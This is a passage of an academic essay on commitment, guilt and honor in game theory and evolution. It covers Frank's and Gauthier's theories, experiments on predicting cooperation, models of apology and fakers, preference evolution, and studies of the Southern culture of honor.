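Players can also predict correctly without detecting any difference in character. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) attribute players' correct predictions to conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if one expects the partner to do so. (In biology, a green beard is any visible mark by which altruists could recognize one another.) Suppose everyone is a conditional cooperator, but some pairs get along when they talk and others don't. The pairs that get along cooperate, and the others defect. Players can then predict their partner's choice from how the conversation went, even though they are all equally trustworthy.

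Many people seem to be conditional cooperators. When Frank, Gilovich and Regan gave a questionnaire to 41 Cornell students who were not studying economics, 66% said they would cooperate with a partner who was certain to cooperate, and 88% said they would defect against a partner who was certain to defect. A constrained maximizer would give both answers. So some of the people who defect in these experiments may be constrained maximizers who misjudged their partners.

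Fehr and Fischbacher also found that selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators, even though players predicted one another's choices better than chance. Comparing earnings tests Frank's theory more directly than measuring accuracy does, because the theory requires honest people to gain at least as much from being recognized as they lose by not cheating. Frank's reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), restates his earlier rule that economists may assume people have unselfish tastes only if those tastes plausibly don't stop them from acquiring resources in competition with others. Under that rule, the cooperators' lower earnings count against his theory unless they make up the difference outside the laboratory.

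### How accurate people would have to be

Gauthier's condition compares *p*, the chance that two constrained agents cooperate when they meet, with *q*, the chance that a maximizer exploits a constrained agent it meets. With the standard payoffs, *p*/*q* must exceed 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained.

No experiment has measured *p* or *q*, so the following comparison is only an illustration. It treats the cooperators in the experiments as constrained agents, the defectors as maximizers, and a prediction of cooperation as a decision to trust. Let *a* be the chance that a constrained agent trusts another constrained agent, and *b* the chance that it trusts a maximizer. In Gauthier's version, two constrained agents both cooperate if each recognizes the other, and otherwise neither does. If their judgments are independent, *p* is *a*² and *q* is *b*.

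If the odds ratio is *k*, then *b* = *a*/(*a* + *k*(1 − *a*)), and therefore

*p*/*q* = *a*²/*b* = *ka* − (*k* − 1)*a*².

Whatever *a* is, *p*/*q* can be no higher than *k*²/(4(*k* − 1)). With *k* at 2.19, that maximum is about 1.01, reached when constrained agents trust 92% of their own kind and 84% of maximizers. Constrained agents therefore do worse than maximizers, however cautious or trusting they are. At the upper end of the confidence interval, where *k* is 3.57, the maximum is only 1.24. To reach 2, the odds ratio would have to be about 6.8. If only half the population were constrained, *p*/*q* would have to exceed 3, which would take an odds ratio of about 10.9.

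This version is unfavorable to constrained agents because it assumes that they get nothing when only one recognizes the other. If instead the one who trusts cooperates and the other defects, they get 0 and 3. These payoffs average out across constrained agents, as in Franssen's refinement of the condition, and *p* becomes *a* rather than *a*². Then *p*/*q* is *a*/*b*, which equals *k* − (*k* − 1)*a*. With *k* at 2.19, this exceeds 2 only if *a* is below about 0.16.

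| Maximizers they trust | Constrained agents they trust | *p*/*q* if failed recognition prevents cooperation | *p*/*q* if the misjudged partner is exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.21 | 2.07 |
| 20% | 35% | 0.63 | 1.77 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 95% | 98% | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Constrained agents therefore do better than maximizers only if people refuse to trust at least 84% of constrained partners, in a population where nearly everyone is constrained. Even then, their average advantage is less than 0.004. People who knew that nearly everyone was constrained would have no reason to be so suspicious. Sparks and colleagues found that players instead expected more cooperation than there was.

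The second calculation is more sensitive to the odds ratio than the first. If the true ratio were 3.57, constraint would be advantageous in a nearly all-constrained population as long as *a* was below about 61%. That is a less extreme level of caution, but still more than we would expect in games with promises, where over 70% of choices were cooperative.

The trust game gives the same threshold, but it doesn't require mutual recognition, and the number of other constrained agents doesn't matter. If first players trust constrained second players with probability *a* and maximizers with probability *b*, a constrained second player averages 1 + *a* and a maximizer averages 1 + 2*b*. If *a* is 69% and *b* is 50%, the constrained player averages 1.69 and the maximizer averages 2.

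The size of the temptation matters. With the same values of *a* and *b*, a constrained second player would do better than a maximizer if exploiting brought less than about 2.37 instead of 3. So the accuracy people show in experiments might be enough to make honesty the better strategy where a cheat gains only slightly more than an honest partner, but it is too low where cheating brings much more, which is where a commitment device is most needed.

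### Longer acquaintance and free choice of partners

People usually know more about those they trust with anything important than they could learn in the ten to thirty minutes these experiments allow. But the experiments include too few acquaintances to show how much this helps. In Brosig's study, the few players who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In the experiment by Sparks and colleagues that found predictions no better than chance, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, compared with 74.5% expected by chance. Sparks and colleagues point out that people who know each other well can use that knowledge either to cooperate or to deceive.

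A calculation suggests how much more evidence people would need. Suppose that each impression of a partner is favorable for 69% of constrained agents and 50% of maximizers, and that an agent trusts only partners who make a favorable impression at least seven times out of nine. If the impressions are independent, the agent will trust 43% of constrained agents and 9% of maximizers. Even if both partners must recognize each other, *p*/*q* is then just over 2, which is enough if nearly everyone is constrained. But a charming liar who makes a good impression once will probably do so again, so nine meetings with the same person provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

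Friends also expect to meet again, and mutual friends would hear about a betrayal. So if friends predict each other's behavior accurately in everyday life, they may be predicting the effects of reputation rather than detecting a conscience.

Choosing their partners could help honest people avoid those they distrust, but a maximizer who is refused can try someone else. If half of the people it approaches will trust it, a maximizer needs two attempts on average, while a constrained agent whom 69% will trust needs about 1.5. Once trusted, the maximizer gets a payoff of 3 and the constrained agent gets 2. Refusals discourage cheating only if each new attempt greatly reduces the payoff, or if people learn whom others have refused or caught cheating.

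In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell found that people who could choose their partners tended to choose the wrong ones. In each session, 14 students sat in full view of one another in two teams of seven. They first played five games with randomly assigned, anonymous partners, which showed how often each student cooperated. In later games, they could choose partners from the other team, and in the last two they bid for them in an auction.

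The students preferred defectors. When they could choose freely, 7% of those who had never cooperated went unchosen, compared with 23% of those who had cooperated in more than two of the first five games. Myagkov and Orbell were surprised enough to repeat the experiment with another class, and the figures were 8% and 21%. In the auctions, bids for defectors were above average more often than bids for cooperators. Only 27 students across both classes had cooperated more than twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The students also had much less information about potential partners than Frank's, who had talked with theirs for half an hour. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that free choice will bring honest people together.

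### What people look for in a partner

Even if people can't read dispositions well, they treat some moral judgments as signs of trustworthiness. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Everett, Pizarro and Crockett told participants how other people had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Across five studies, participants saw people who rejected such sacrifices as more moral and more trustworthy than people who endorsed them. Participants also preferred those who rejected the sacrifices as partners and trusted them more in economic games.

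We would expect this preference if people worry that someone willing to sacrifice one person for a good enough reason might one day find a reason to sacrifice them. It doesn't show that those who refuse to push are in fact more honest. Anyone can say they would refuse, so a maximizer who knew about the preference could easily take advantage of it.

Everett and a larger group of colleagues extended the work during the Covid-19 pandemic, with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants put less trust in leaders who supported harming some people to save a greater number, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help people impartially, for example by sending medicine wherever it would do the most good, even abroad. People therefore object to using someone as a means to the greater good, not to concern for the greater good itself.

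In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested whether people signal that they can be trusted by helping without weighing the cost. In the first experiment, a player decided whether to help someone else at a personal cost, and could find out the exact cost before deciding. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The second player could always see whether the first had helped, but only in some games whether the first had checked the cost. The second experiment looked at how long the first player spent considering the cost, instead of whether they checked it.

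People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated first, and they also proved more trustworthy when they held someone else's money.

This can work because not looking is riskier for some people than for others. Suppose that helping will lower the helper's payoff by either 0.2 or 2, with equal probability. Someone who would help in either case loses 1.1 on average whether or not she looks, so she gives up nothing by not looking. Someone who would help only if the loss were 0.2 gives up the chance to avoid losing 2. He may still decide not to look if the trust he gains is worth more than that. People calculated less when observed, which shows that they do manage the impression they make.

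These preferences favor Frank's honest partner over Gauthier's constrained maximizer. A person with a strong conscience may never consider cheating, but a constrained maximizer has to assess the deal and her partner before she does her part. If she hesitates, her partner may not be able to tell whether she is making that assessment or calculating what she could gain by cheating.

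## Whether selection favors the constrained once signals can be faked

Any sign that earns trust is useful to fakers, who show the signs of a constrained disposition without having it. Suppose first players in the trust game hand over the resource to anyone who helps others without weighing what they might lose. An honest second player who shows this sign gets 2, and a faker who shows it gets 3. If the more successful type becomes more common, fakers will spread until they make up half of those who show the sign. First players will then do no better by trusting than by declining, so the sign will stop earning trust.

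This won't happen if showing the sign lowers a faker's payoff enough. If it lowers an honest agent's payoff by *h* and a faker's by *f*, the honest agent is left with 2 − *h* and the faker with 3 − *f*. The honest agent does better only if *f* exceeds *h* by more than 1. Frank's claim that the bodily signs of emotion are hard to imitate means that *f* is large. The experiments with strangers suggest that it often isn't, at least in a short conversation.

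Biologists and economists study such problems by asking which strategies are evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population follows it, the few who follow another do worse and die out. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is stable because a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defectors get 1 from each other. Cooperating is unstable because a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperators get 2. For Frank's theory to work, a disposition such as guilt has to be stable even when some newcomers fake it.

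### Why the same apology costs a faker more

O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, describes a sign of remorse that could be a greater burden for fakers. Bob makes cupcakes for Allison, who pays him one a day. One Friday he steals a second one, then offers to clean the entire factory to prove his remorse. If he means to keep to the agreement for the rest of his working life, cleaning the factory is little work compared with the benefit of keeping the job. If he means to steal again the next day, he gains only one extra cupcake for the same work.

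Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, turned this idea into an evolutionary model. Pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, and after each round there is a fixed chance of another. Agents also make mistakes. In most of the results, one choice in a hundred goes wrong, so an agent that meant to cooperate defects, or the reverse. There are five strategies:

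- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect.
- Grim triggers cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the dealing.
- Guilt-prone agents act like grim triggers, except that they apologize after defecting by accident and forgive partners who apologize.
- Fakers always defect, and apologize each time.

Apologies are useful because agents sometimes defect by accident. If interactions last 20 rounds on average, more than a quarter of pairs of grim triggers will lose some of the benefits of cooperation after an accidental defection. Two guilt-prone agents can recover, but their readiness to forgive also gives fakers a chance to exploit them. The model includes two protections against this. Apologizing lowers the apologizer's payoff, and a fake apology succeeds only with probability *p*, whereas a genuine one always succeeds.

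Suppose an agent can always expect 19 more rounds. A guilt-prone agent that apologizes successfully after an accident gets 2 instead of 1 in each of those rounds, a gain of 19. A faker that apologizes successfully gets 3 instead of 1 in the next round only, a gain of 2, and then has to apologize again.

We can estimate roughly how much an apology must reduce the apologizer's payoff to keep fakers out of a guilt-prone population. For simplicity, we ignore accidents and assume that a faker whose apology fails stops apologizing and gets 1 in every later round. In each round of faking, the faker gets 1 more than an honest agent would, minus the payoff lost by apologizing. The apology fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the faker then gets 1 less than an honest agent in each remaining round. If the faker can expect *L* later rounds, faking is a losing strategy when an apology reduces its payoff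 by more than 1 − (1 − *p*)*L*.

| Fake apologies that succeed | Minimum cost, 5 rounds on average | Minimum cost, 20 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.60 | none |
| 80% | 0.20 | none |

If fakes always succeed, an apologizer has to give up more than the 1 unit that a faker gains by defecting. If one fake in ten fails and dealings are long, the apologizer doesn't have to give up anything. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's full model, which includes accidents, the required sacrifice also rises as guilt becomes easier to fake and falls as dealings become longer.

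Partners therefore don't have to be very good at telling real guilt from false, because a faker has to convince them after every round and a guilt-prone agent only after its rare accidents. But this assumes that each fake apology succeeds or fails independently of the others. A faker who is good at looking sorry may succeed nearly every time, and only a cost close to 1 would deter them. The calculation also assumes that fakers stay with a partner who has stopped believing them. A faker who can leave for a new partner who knows nothing of their past loses much less when an apology fails.

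The model also supports Frank's view less than it seems to. In a long interaction with a guilt-prone partner, a straightforward maximizer would behave just as the guilt-prone agent does, because it gives up only 0.4 by apologizing to recover 19. Rosenstock and O'Connor grant that an organism doesn't need to feel guilt to behave this way. They reason that since humans do feel guilt, and guilt makes them apologize, guilt will benefit people wherever apologizing does.

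### How guilt could take hold

Guilt can be stable in this model, but so can defection. In a population of defectors, a lone guilt-prone agent cooperates in the first round, gets 0, and then defects like everyone else, so it ends up 1 unit behind.

Without fakers, a small share of guilt-prone agents would be enough to change this. Over 20 rounds, again ignoring accidents, two guilt-prone agents get 40 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a guilt-prone agent meets a defector, the guilt-prone agent gets 19 and the defector gets 22. Guilt-prone agents therefore do better on average once they make up more than about 5% of the population. Grim triggers would do equally well, because without accidents no one needs to apologize.

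Fakers make it harder for guilt to spread because they exploit the guilt-prone individuals they meet. But when fakers become common, they mostly meet one another and lose out by making apologies that bring them nothing, so plain defectors do better and replace them. A population that fakers have invaded can therefore end up with no guilt and no apologies.

To estimate how likely guilt is to evolve, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers, with interactions averaging 20 rounds. They counted how many populations became entirely guilt-prone and how many ended in defection. When fake apologies succeeded 95% of the time, guilt evolved most often if apologizing reduced an agent's payoff by 0.4. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best reduction was 0.2. At lower success rates, any reduction made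 guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened honest agents and deterred few additional fakers.

These costs are higher than the minimum in the table above, probably because a population has to survive its fakers before guilt becomes common, and a higher cost removes them sooner. The cost also falls mostly on fakers. At a cost of 0.4 and a success rate of 95%, a faker loses about 4 units over an interaction with a guilt-prone partner, while a guilt-prone agent that slips once in a hundred rounds loses an average of 0.08. Guilt does even better if partners can demand more from those who seem insincere.

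The model does not explain how apologizing and forgiving came to go together. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare the combination to a secret handshake, since it works only among agents who both give the signal and respond to it.

In a one-shot game, a cost of this kind can't separate the honest from the fakers, because each pays it once. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models such a case. Before a single prisoner's dilemma, two players can accept a joint commitment, which costs each of them something if both accept. They can then cooperate, defect, or walk away for a small safe payoff. Being free to leave made players more willing to commit, but cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as committing cost anything.

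Cooperation became common only when an institution rewarded committed players who went on to cooperate. With each payoff 1 lower than the standard value, a reward of about 0.75 was enough, and agents who committed and then defected almost disappeared. When the institution also rewarded committed players who walked away, some agents committed just to collect the reward and leave. Because the reward is a form of outside enforcement, these results don't show that an inner disposition could survive without it.

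### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

A person who feels guilty toward everyone is easy to exploit. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) compares this kind of guilt with a more selective kind. All the guilt-prone agents in the model start by defecting. Agents with non-social guilt feel bad about this whatever their partner feels, while agents with social guilt feel bad only if their partner also feels guilty about defecting. Feeling guilty lowers an agent's payoff, and social guilt lowers it further because the agent has to find out what its partner feels. Some guilty agents then switch to cooperating, while others keep defecting.

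Suppose two agents play ten rounds, and cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. An agent with non-social guilt who meets a guiltless defector will defect once, feel guilty, and cooperate for the other nine rounds. It loses 9 from cooperating and more from the guilt itself, while the defector gains 18. An agent with social guilt sees that its partner feels no guilt, so it keeps defecting and loses only what it spends on checking.

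When any agent could meet any other, only social guilt evolved, and only if the cost of checking was low. With the payoffs above, social guilt has the advantage over plain defection if the cost of guilt plus 11 times the cost of checking is less than 9. If guilt costs 1, checking must cost less than about 0.73. Even then, agents with non-social guilt do better than agents with social guilt because they avoid the cost of checking. Defectors then exploit and replace them, after which social guilt can spread again.

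Guilt also has to hurt enough to deter defection. If an agent loses less by feeling guilty than by cooperating, it does better to keep defecting and feel guilty each time. Similarly, apologies that always succeed deter fakers only if they lose more by apologizing than they gain by defecting. But Cimpeanu and colleagues don't include agents who only pretend to feel guilt. Social guilt protects an agent only if its partner's guilt is real, so a convincing faker could exploit a socially guilty agent the way a defector exploits one whose guilt is non-social.

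The results change if agents deal only with their neighbors and copy whichever neighbors do well, because similar agents then form clusters. On a grid where everyone had four neighbors, social guilt dominated over a wide range of costs, as long as checking lowered an agent's payoff only slightly. Some agents with non-social guilt also survived, protected by neighbors who cooperated. Non-social guilt did best on networks where a few agents had very many connections. On those networks, non-social guilt became common across the range of costs that Cimpeanu and colleagues tried when cooperation gave the partner a benefit of 4 instead of 2.

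### Commitment without kinship or repetition

The two standard explanations for how cooperation evolves are clusters of similar agents and repeated dealings. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment is a different mechanism that needs neither. In their trust game, the second player can return 4 of 6 euros, which lowers the second player's payoff by 4 euros and raises the first player's by the same amount.

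Kinship couldn't explain why the second player returns the money if a euro is worth the same to both players. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping a relative if the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness is greater than the cost. Here the benefit equals the cost, so the relatedness would have to be more than 1, which is impossible even for identical twins. The players also never meet again, so the second player can't be returning the money for the sake of later deals. But a second player known to be committed to returning 4 euros ends with 2 instead of nothing.

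Partner choice can add to this advantage, since a first player who can choose between two second players will pick the committed one. But the advantage doesn't require partner choice, because commitment also changes what an existing partner does.

Akdeniz and van Veelen think this could explain why humans cooperate more than other apes. Members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups, and their interactions are repeated no more often. But people make a living by planning ahead and working together, which often requires one person to do their part before the other. The second person can then cheat, an opportunity that rarely arises in other species, so people have more to gain from being able to commit.

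Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge the faker problem but propose to set it aside and look at how people behave. Since people do return money in experiments, they infer that we somehow evolved to be committed. This inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations, such as Delton and colleagues' proposal that people are generous to a stranger because they might meet the stranger again.

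### Preferences that others can see

Economists have used models in which preferences evolve to study how much the value of commitment depends on whether partners can recognize it. Agents in these models do whatever they most prefer, but their material payoffs determine how many offspring they have. Someone who prefers to honor trust will do so, and selection then acts on the 2 units this brings, regardless of how good honoring trust feels.

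Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, analyzed a general version in which agents meet at random. If agents can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it wastes none of the available gains. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, mutual defection wastes 1 unit for each player. A mutant that cooperates only with its own kind can therefore invade a population of defectors, just as Gauthier's constrained agents do better than maximizers when everyone's disposition is visible.

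If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must also be an equilibrium among selfish players. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that everyone defects. In the trust game, the honest share of second players falls to half, just as it did among those who showed a sign that fakers could copy, and first players stop trusting. Second players then lose nothing by being honest, because nobody gets the chance to cheat. But whenever a first player trusts a stranger by mistake, maximizers gain more than honest players do, so honesty will continue to decline.

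Real people are somewhere in between, and Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that it matters how they fall short of perfect recognition. Dekel and colleagues had found that an equilibrium like mutual defection can lose its stability even if agents only very rarely see a partner's preferences with certainty. Pardo found that if agents instead get an almost uninformative signal of those preferences, such an equilibrium is stable however often they get it.

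The difference follows from Gauthier's inequality. A mutant that cooperates only when it is certain its partner is another mutant can never lose by cooperating, so even a rare opportunity makes it better off than the defectors. A mutant that relies on a vague impression will sometimes cooperate with a defector, and while mutants are rare, they lose more from these mistakes than they gain from cooperating with one another. The impressions people form in half an hour of conversation seem to be this vague, so they couldn't have helped the first few constrained agents spread through a population that mixed at random.

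### When like meets like

Constraint can evolve even when preferences are hidden, if agents tend to meet others of their own type. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this tendency with an index that is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself. They argue that the index is often above 0 because people deal with relatives, neighbors, and others who share their culture or religion.

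Alger and Weibull found that, under fairly general conditions, selection favors agents who are partly selfish and partly moral. Such an agent gives some weight to the payoff it would get given what its partner does, and some to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way it does. The second consideration resembles Immanuel Kant's advice to act only on principles that one could want everyone to follow. The weight an agent gives it is the agent's degree of morality, and the stable degree equals the index of assortativity.

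Suppose an agent with a degree of morality *m* faces the standard payoffs and expects its partner to cooperate. Cooperating has a selfish value of 2 and a moral value of 2. Defecting has a selfish value of 3 and a moral value of 1, which is what each player gets if both defect. Weighting these values by 1 − *m* and *m* gives a total of 3 − 2*m* for defecting, so the agent cooperates if *m* is greater than one half. The threshold is the same if it expects its partner to defect.

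Selection produces the same threshold. If a few cooperators enter a population of defectors and half of their meetings are with each other, they average a payoff of 1, the same as the defectors. If more than half of their meetings are with each other, the cooperators do better and spread.

Fakers don't threaten this kind of morality, because nobody relies on a sign. For the same reason, it isn't commitment in Frank's or Gauthier's sense. A moral agent treats every partner alike, and it benefits because its partners tend to be moral too, not because they trust it. Fakers could become a problem again if people use a sign, such as an accent or a style of worship, to find their own kind, since an outsider might learn to imitate it.

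Alger and Weibull also take who meets whom as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) treats this as a gap, because people's preferences affect whom they choose to deal with. If people can sort themselves into pairs, preferences that combine a liking for one's own kind with efficient cooperation can be stable. If preferences are hidden, that liking has to be stronger for people to seek out their own kind. Selection that favors cooperation can therefore also favor a reluctance to deal with outsiders.

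### Whether these models explain guilt

Several feelings could lead people to apologize, forgive or cooperate. Ramsey and Deem, in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, object that Frank's theory doesn't explain why people evolved guilt in particular. Frank thought partners could recognize a trustworthy person by involuntary signs or by reputation. But psychologists have found little evidence that guilt has a distinctive facial expression or posture. A good reputation doesn't single out guilt either, because others know only that the person cooperated, possibly out of sympathy or fear.

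Ramsey and Deem think Frank and later writers have focused too much on the guilt people expect to feel, which deters them from cheating. The guilt people feel afterward is harder to explain. It makes them confess, accept punishment and offer compensation, and clinicians associate it with depression and anxiety. Someone who confesses leaves the group to decide how to treat him, so guilt could benefit him only if others were inclined to forgive.

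Ramsey and Deem explain this by arguing that empathy evolved before guilt. Seeing a wrongdoer suffer distresses other people, makes them less angry, and gives them a reason to relieve the suffering by taking him back. They add that this fills a gap in the models of apology, which assume forgiveness without explaining it.

Empathy is also easy to exploit. Ramsey and Deem mention that psychopaths reoffend often but are especially successful at obtaining parole. They expect exploiting empathy was harder in small communities, where people remembered and discussed what others had done. They also think making amends is good evidence that someone feels guilt, because few people would take on the risks and losses involved without the feeling that usually drives it.

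Kurth, in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, replies that most of this applies equally to shame. The usual view is that guilt is about what a person has done and leads to repair, while shame is about the person as a whole and leads to hiding or aggression. Much of the evidence for that view comes from a questionnaire that tended to describe guilt in terms of helpful responses and shame in terms of harmful ones. Studies using other methods found much less difference. Ramsey and Deem also cite experiments in which mock jurors read about remorseful defendants, but some of those defendants were sobbing with downcast eyes, which looks more like shame.

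Kurth argues that shame probably came first. Its recognizable display resembles the submissive behavior of other primates, and children show shame earlier than guilt. If empathy led people to forgive those who looked ashamed, shame was already restoring cooperation, and it is unclear why a second painful emotion would have evolved to do much the same thing. Kurth thinks guilt is more likely a product of culture that became useful when communities grew too large for gossip and scolding to keep order. Some small-scale societies have no word for guilt. Kurth extends the objection to Frank, arguing that he too paid too little attention to how much guilt and shame have in common.

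The models of apology can't settle this dispute, because they would give the same results for shame or for a habit people learned from their parents. O'Connor says the models show when guilt would benefit an individual, whether it spreads through genes or through culture.

Frank could accept that people learn to feel guilty, but it is a bigger problem for him if guilt has no distinctive look. Apologies and amends can show that someone feels guilty, but only after they have done something wrong, which is too late to help a stranger decide whether to trust them in a one-shot game. For that, Frank needs other signs of a conscience, such as blushing when lying.

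## When commitment serves threats or leaves out the weak

Frank and Gauthier recommend dispositions such as guilt and honesty for the benefits they bring an agent once others expect the agent to act on them. Threats depend on expectations just as promises do, so their arguments might also favor dispositions that few people would call moral, such as vengefulness or a willingness to exploit anyone too weak to retaliate.

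### A larger share of the same money

The experiment with angry faces used the ultimatum game, in which a responder can accept a proposer's split of a sum of money or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the sum is 4 euros and offers must be in whole euros. A responder who cares only about money will accept 1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer keeps at least 3. But if the proposer knows that the responder would reject anything below 2, the proposer does best to offer 2.

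Commitment makes both players better off in the trust game, but in the ultimatum game it only shifts 1 euro from the proposer to the responder, leaving the total at 4. The responder can also commit to demanding more than a fair share. A responder known to reject anything below 3 will get 3, since the proposer prefers 1 to nothing. A mafia boss who destroys businesses that pay too little protection money relies on the same kind of commitment, and he may be much richer than his victims.

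If some proposers don't notice the commitment, the players' total payoff falls. Suppose a responder would reject an offer of 1 euro, and 60% of proposers notice this and offer 2. The rest offer 1 and get nothing. The responder averages 1.2 euros, more than the 1 euro an undemanding responder would get, while the proposers' average falls from 3 euros to 1.2. The commitment benefits the responder even though 40% of the money is lost.

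People who reject low offers in experiments seem to react to the proposer as well as to the amount. Blount found in 1995 that they rejected fewer low offers when a computer had generated them. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that they rejected an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, responders demanded more when future proposers could see their past decisions, which suggests they understood the value of seeming tough. Many still turned down money when nobody could see their record.

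Responders don't seem to be defending the division with the largest total value. Kagel, Kim and Moser had players divide chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. To maximize the total value, proposers should have given more chips to responders who valued them more, but they gave those responders fewer.

Partner choice favors trustworthy people but works against tough bargainers, because a proposer who can choose between responders will prefer one who accepts low offers. Toughness is therefore most useful against people who can't choose another partner.

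### Honor and the answer to an insult

Honor is a readiness to accept losses both to keep one's word and to answer insults. These go together because other people believe the promises and threats of a man who does what he says. Answering insults is harder to explain, since an insult takes nothing that retaliation could recover.

In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues explain retaliation for small affronts as deterrence. Thieves can drive off a herder's animals and leave him with nothing, and where the law is weak or far away, he has to protect himself. If he lets even a small affront pass, others learn that he is an easy target, so he retaliates to warn the whole community. Many settlers of the American South came from lawless herding regions on the fringes of Britain to a frontier that had little law of its own. According to a North Carolina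 proverb, every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth." Cohen and colleagues think these norms outlasted the conditions that made them useful.

This account predicts that southerners will approve of violence only for certain purposes, and surveys and crime figures fit the prediction. White southern men were no more likely than northerners to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to endorse it to defend a home or respond to an affront. White men in the South also committed more homicides than those in the North, but only in arguments and other conflicts, not during crimes such as robbery.

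Cohen and colleagues then ran three experiments to test how Southern and Northern white male students at the University of Michigan reacted to an insult. Each student walked down a narrow hallway to deliver a questionnaire. On the way, a man working for the experimenters bumped into some of them and called them an obscene name. Students in a control group made the same walk without the insult.

In the first experiment, 83 students completed a story in which a man keeps making advances to another man's fiancée. In the second, the experimenters used saliva samples from 173 students to measure the hormones cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises before contests for dominance. In the third, a man who did not know where the 148 students came from rated how domineering they seemed when they shook his hand.

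| | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Dominance rating | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

The third experiment also included a game of chicken. A 6-foot-3, 250-pound man came down the middle of the hallway, which had room for only one person. Southerners in the control group stepped aside when he was 9 feet away, but insulted southerners waited until he was about 3 feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

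Insulted southerners did not become hostile in general. They saw no more anger in photographs of faces, were no more likely to expect a fight in ambiguous situations, and didn't volunteer for stronger electric shocks to prove their toughness.

Cohen and colleagues expected public insults to have stronger effects than private ones. Southerners thought that a witness to the insult saw them as less manly, but in most respects they reacted much the same way when nobody had seen it. Frank would expect this of an emotion that evolved or spread because it deterred attacks, since a person who feels insulted doesn't first work out who is watching.

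The hormone and hallway results are less secure than they appear from the figures. The experimenters compared insulted southerners with the other three groups combined, which could give a positive result even if the insult affected northerners just as much. They checked for differences that their prediction didn't explain and found no significant ones, but such a check can easily miss real differences in groups this small. They also widened their definition of a southerner in the later experiments to find enough students.

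Other research has tested the idea outside the laboratory. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Southern and western companies responded with more understanding than northern ones. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) points out that some of the differences a textbook reports from this work were not statistically significant. Later fieldwork measured how strongly people held honor norms, rather than relying on where they grew up. When insulted, people with strong honor norms were angrier, less fearful and less resigned than those with weak ones. Unlike the Michigan students, they also saw more anger in what came afterward.

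Honor depends on social pressure as well as feeling. White southern men in the surveys were more likely to say that someone who failed to fight was "not much of a man," so a man who would rather let an insult pass may fight to avoid their contempt. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier separate these two motives. A suicide bomber who wants vengeance for his tarnished honor values the attack in itself, but he may still falter at the last moment. One who has recorded a video announcing his plan is more reliable, because backing out would get him and his family ostracized. Terrorist organizations use both motives. The same combination of inner feeling and outside penalty makes people keep their marriage vows.

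### Two families that cannot stop

A commitment to answer every offense deters people who would rather avoid a fight, but it doesn't deter someone with the same commitment. In Parfit's story of the bomb and the coconut, two men share an island. One is committed to carrying out his threats, in the hope of making the other his slave, and the other is equally committed to ignoring them so that he can stay free. Because neither gives way, the bomb explodes and both lose what their commitments were meant to secure.

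In a feud, each act of revenge is also a new offense. Suppose a raid takes 3 units from the victims and uses up 1 unit of the raiders' own resources, and each raid has a 90% chance of provoking another in return. A quarrel then leads to ten raids on average, about five by each family, and each family loses about 20 units. If a reputation for vengeance saves each family 2 units a year in thefts, the losses from one quarrel equal ten years of those savings. If only one of the families were vengeful, the quarrel would end after at most one act of revenge.

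A family that ends the feud by not avenging the latest killing loses its reputation, and may expect everyone else to steal from it more often. Each family can therefore have a good reason for its next raid, even though both would have been better off if neither had cared about honor.

### Whether rational agents would yield to threats

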